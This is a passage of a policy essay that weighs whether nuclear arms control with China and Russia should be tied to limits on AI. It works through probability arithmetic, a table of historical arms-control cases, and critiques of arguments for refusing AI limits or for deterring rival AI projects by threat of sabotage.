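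Cooper's main precedent is NATO's decision in December 1979 to deploy almost 600 American missiles in Europe from 1983, unless Moscow first agreed to limit its own medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the deployments began. In January 1985 it agreed to new talks with parallel tracks for medium-range missiles, strategic arms and space. Cooper acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to establish, but the timing supports his argument. Gorbachev did not take power until March 1985, so his leadership cannot explain why the Soviet Union agreed to new talks, though it may well explain the 1987 treaty.

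Cooper's argument concerns nuclear forces and missile defence, and the NATO example does not carry over easily to AI. NATO was offering to trade missiles for missiles. Both sides could count them, and the alliance could deploy or remove its own as it chose. A government that promised to give up an AI model could keep a copy, and in the United States a private company would probably own the model.

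Cooper's history of the nuclear freeze is more useful for AI. In 1967 the United States had far more nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union seemed ahead in missile defence. President Lyndon Johnson proposed that both sides freeze their nuclear forces and give up missile defence. Moscow refused and suggested cuts to equal levels with no limits on defence. By the early 1980s the advantages had reversed, and each government was making roughly the argument it had once rejected. If positions on AI also follow relative advantage, the leading country will resist limits and the one behind will ask for them, whatever either says about safety. The United States leads in AI while China is adding warheads faster, so each has something the other would like to limit.

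Albertson points out that Russia and China have rejected American offers of restraint that they had previously sought, including on missile defence. They may have doubted that the next president would honour the offers. An American promise about AI would raise the same doubt, and compliance would be harder to check.

### Keeping the tracks apart

The package calculation assumes that neither deal could succeed alone. Suppose instead that a nuclear deal has a 40 per cent chance of success and an AI deal has an independent 30 per cent chance. Governments that negotiate them separately then have a 58 per cent chance of getting at least one, compared with a 12 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.3) of getting anything if each deal takes effect only with the other.

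To make up for this and bring the nuclear deal's chance back to 40 per cent, linkage would have to raise the chance of each deal to about 63 per cent. The two chances are probably not independent, since both depend on whether the leaders want to cooperate. But even if the AI deal succeeded only in cases where the nuclear deal would also have succeeded, requiring both would leave the nuclear deal with a 30 per cent chance.

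Linked agreements are also more fragile after signature. An agreement with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing in any year has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If two such agreements are linked so that the collapse of either ends both, the chance that they last ten years falls to 36 per cent.

An AI condition would also add to existing conditions. US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno wants any new agreement to cover Russia's entire nuclear arsenal and China's build-up, according to CGSR (2026), the security research centre where Albertson works. Each extra requirement gives another government or legislature a chance to refuse.

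Lindsay Rand argued for separation in a 2024 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, warning that states would block progress on one subject to get their way on another. She proposed that governments discuss AI in a dedicated forum that included technical experts, and later bring the results into nuclear diplomacy. They would start with a narrow subject, such as using AI to analyse satellite images for treaty verification. Her model was the Geneva group on autonomous weapons, where the United States and Russia have since had much of the text removed. A forum of two or three countries would have fewer vetoes, but it would include the two governments that insisted on those cuts.

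Singer also wants narrow talks. He argues that Washington should again reject any exchange of chips for Chinese safety commitments, and that a "grand bargain" to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. He proposes that the two countries discuss how to test models for extreme risks, without revealing the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. This topic is more promising than it was in 2024 because Chinese researchers now run such tests themselves. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that the results from one Chinese laboratory resembled his company's.

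The practical weakness of separation is that one government cannot impose it on another. Echols reports in *US ready for nuclear talks with Russia and China without preconditions* that Jake Sullivan's 2023 offer of talks did not depend on settling other disputes first. Russia still kept inspectors out because of Ukraine, and China later ended its consultations because of Taiwan.

Still, a government can at least avoid adding conditions of its own and look for subjects that its rival has little interest in holding back, such as the human-control pledge. Acton and colleagues offer a compromise between linking and separating. They designed nine arms control measures that China, Russia and the United States could adopt individually or as a package, so the failure of one need not block the others.

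Separate nuclear talks would still have to deal with AI that threatens launchers or submarines. In those talks, limits on equipment such as radar satellites would cover only the part of the problem that other countries can see.

### Starting with AI in nuclear command

Rand considered AI in nuclear command too contentious and too vague for a first discussion. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes the opposite and has launched a project on the subject. It argues that traditional nuclear diplomacy has stalled, while concern about AI has brought governments into talks. Nuclear risk reduction might therefore "piggyback" on that momentum, if proposals take account of what Beijing would accept.

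Perry World House also replies to two common doubts. Although the technology moves quickly, armed forces adopt it slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. And although private companies build most AI, their involvement means many testing methods are already public, which makes them easier to mention in an agreement than the methods of a secret weapons programme. The point about slow adoption is convincing for systems that transmit launch orders, which militaries change with great caution. It is less convincing for cyberattacks on those systems, since an intelligence service could start using a new model soon after its release.

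Two other institutions favour a similar start. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls military AI the "most tractable" part of the AI agenda because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. It suggests that specialists first work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, then turn to conventional cases such as a collision between an autonomous ship and a rival's vessel. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) starts from China's refusal to discuss warhead numbers. It suggests that one side could describe how it thinks a particular AI system might lead to nuclear escalation, and the other could correct any mistakes. It adds that the two countries could practise handling an AI emergency in their crisis exercises.

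These steps may be easy to agree on only because neither side has to give up much. CNAS tells sceptics that talks need not constrain American capabilities because Washington already has a policy on military AI. China could make the same argument. The record since 2024 adds to the doubt. The human-control pledge led to nothing further in 2025. Nine days after the Shenzhen summit, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the latest understanding would work.

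Supporters can reply that a narrow start is meant to get officials talking regularly, and that China did agree at Shenzhen to a dialogue on nuclear risks. But the declaration does not mention AI, and no evidence shows that the AI talks led to it. Kimball said of the summit that "we need much more than rhetoric", as quoted by The Korea Times. The approach would have better evidence behind it if the officials who first met to discuss AI went on to negotiate a concession from China, such as a standing promise to notify Washington of missile launches.

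### Refusing limits on AI

Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, reject AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They argue that American courts and agencies would make companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Inspectors could not detect the violations, they say, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They add that China trails in advanced models and chips, so a limit that slowed both countries would help it catch up. They want the United States instead to develop AI as fast as it can and deny its rivals chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent.

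Their most useful historical point is that the victors of the First World War knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to respond. Even perfect inspections would not make an AI condition effective if the government harmed by a violation chose to ignore it.

Dodge and Hochberg are less consistent about verification. They cite chip smuggling and Chinese organisations seeking American chips through cloud services as evidence that nobody could enforce an AI treaty. Yet the export controls they favour also depend on finding those chips. Washington can tighten export controls without China's consent, unlike a treaty, but they leave China with enough computing power for many military uses. They also would not stop a Chinese early-warning program from mistaking a rocket launch for an attack. The argument for refusal is therefore much stronger against limits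 on frontier AI than against rules for nuclear command.

They also cite estimates that American control over key technologies has a "half-life" of five to ten years. They say that Claude 4.7, an AI model, wrote most of the part of the article containing this claim, and that they then edited it. If the estimates are right, between a quarter and a half of the present advantage will remain after ten years. That would be a reason to trade some of it now, while China still wants relief or restraint enough to make concessions in return.

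Dodge and Hochberg would presumably answer that China would cheat on whatever it promised. But if the United States limited AI in exchange for Chinese nuclear limits, China's promises would partly cover missiles and silos, which American satellites can watch. The United States would be making the promise that is hard to check, and if American law is as effective as they say, Beijing would have more reason to believe that promise. Beijing may not share their confidence in American law, and satellites would not count warheads in storage. Even so, their objection is weaker against this kind of exchange than against a treaty in which both countries limit only AI.

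A state can refuse AI limits and still accept nuclear ones. Dodge and Hochberg, however, lean towards refusing both, since they endorse the strategist Colin Gray's view that meaningful arms control between such adversaries is politically impossible. START I limited American and Russian forces for 15 years, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

### Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

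Some strategists expect governments to restrain each other's AI without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each major power would hold back because it would know that its rivals might sabotage any AI project that seemed about to give it a decisive advantage. The paper presents this as a situation that may soon exist, and says it is not advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

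The idea avoids lengthy negotiations and a weak enforcement clause because the threat itself is the enforcement, and it would also work without trust. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. On that view, such threats will arise whether or not scholars approve, and the task is to make them stable.

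Deterrence by sabotage still faces the problem of verification, because a government has to know that a rival is approaching the dangerous point before it can threaten a response. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that detecting this is harder than the proposal assumes, and an essay from the Modern War Institute lists the visibility of such thresholds among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that the proposal also includes limits on a country's own AI development. It would therefore require much the same restraint as a treaty while giving each side fewer ways to confirm it.

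*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says governments could increase both visibility and the ability to sabotage, but it describes the arrangement's stability as very uncertain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how the arrangement might fail. As AI projects improve their security, covert methods may stop working, which would leave only the threat of a missile attack, a dangerous basis for restraint between nuclear powers. Relying on that threat could also make nuclear and conventional arms control harder, since a government that used missiles to deter a rival's AI project would be reluctant to give them up.

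### The cases side by side

None of these positions has been tested directly, because no government is known to have made a nuclear limit depend on AI restraint. The table compares the closest cases and, at the bottom, includes two recent agreements that had no known condition attached.

| Case | What depended on what | Could the other side observe it? | Who would bear the cost? | Did the condition last? | Result |
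|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-range missiles, 1986–87 | Their removal, on limits to SDI | Tests in space yes, laboratory work no | United States | Moscow dropped it | INF Treaty in December 1987 |
| START I, 1991 | Soviet adherence, on US compliance with the ABM Treaty | Withdrawal yes, some breaches disputed | United States | Moscow reduced it to a unilateral statement | In force until 2009 |
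| START II, 2000–02 | Entry into force, on US approval of the 1997 missile-defence agreements | Yes | United States | Yes | Never took effect |
| New START extension, 2019–21 | Extension, on China's participation | Yes | China | Washington softened it, then dropped it | Five-year extension |
| New START inspections, 2023–26 | Access for inspectors, on US policy in Ukraine | Partly | United States and Ukraine | Yes | No inspections |
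| US-China consultations, 2024 | A second round, on arms sales to Taiwan | Yes | United States and Taiwan | Yes | No second round |
| Limits after New START, 2025–26 | For Russia, on US missile defence; for the US, on China's inclusion | Missile defence partly, China's inclusion yes | United States; China | Yes | No limits |
| Geneva AI talks, 2024 | Reportedly, Chinese safety commitments on access to chips | Chip sales mostly, safety commitments hardly | United States | It seemed less important by 2026 | No commitments |
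| Human-control pledge, 2024 | No condition | Not applicable | Neither side, or very little | Not applicable | Same sentence in both readouts |
| Shenzhen summit, 2026 | No known condition | Not applicable | Neither side, or very little | Not applicable | Promised nuclear-risk dialogue and a loose AI understanding |

China may never have made chips a formal condition in Geneva. Excluding that case leaves seven in which a government set a condition. In three, the government dropped or loosened the condition and the agreement went ahead. In the other four, it kept the condition and got no agreement. If dropping or loosening a condition made no difference and the cases were independent, the chance that the three agreements would fall in exactly those three cases would be one in 35.

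That figure overstates the strength of the evidence. A government that insists on a condition its rival has refused cannot reach an agreement, so the pattern is partly true by definition. The governments that gave way may have done so because they already wanted a deal. The cases also overlap heavily, since the United States took part in all seven and Moscow in six, and four of them concerned missile defence.

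The INF Treaty and the New START extension show that linkage can delay an agreement that both sides are willing to sign on its own. They are real examples of the loss in the probability calculation. START II shows that a condition can fail even when everyone can see whether it has been met. In terms of the package example, the United States stood to lose more from the missile-defence agreements than it would gain from the treaty.

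The cases cannot show that packages usually fail. When a linkage succeeds, it tends to become part of the treaty text, and people stop calling it a condition. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of promises is one example, and adding others like it would raise the apparent success rate. The table also omits deals that governments never proposed because they expected a refusal.

It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to AI. Hatz describes researchers who look for models of AI governance in civil aviation, climate science, particle physics and many arms control treaties. With so many precedents, a writer can find one to support almost any design. Most of the conditions in the table concerned public events, such as a vote, an arms sale or a withdrawal from a treaty. The condition most like a limit on AI research was the one on SDI, and the two governments never agreed on what counted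 as a laboratory.

The two agreements with no known conditions attached give some support to the case for keeping nuclear and AI talks separate, or for starting with nuclear command. China accepted both while refusing to negotiate over its arsenal. But neither agreement limited a weapon or an AI system, so they give more reason to think governments will sign modest statements than to think those statements will lead to anything larger.
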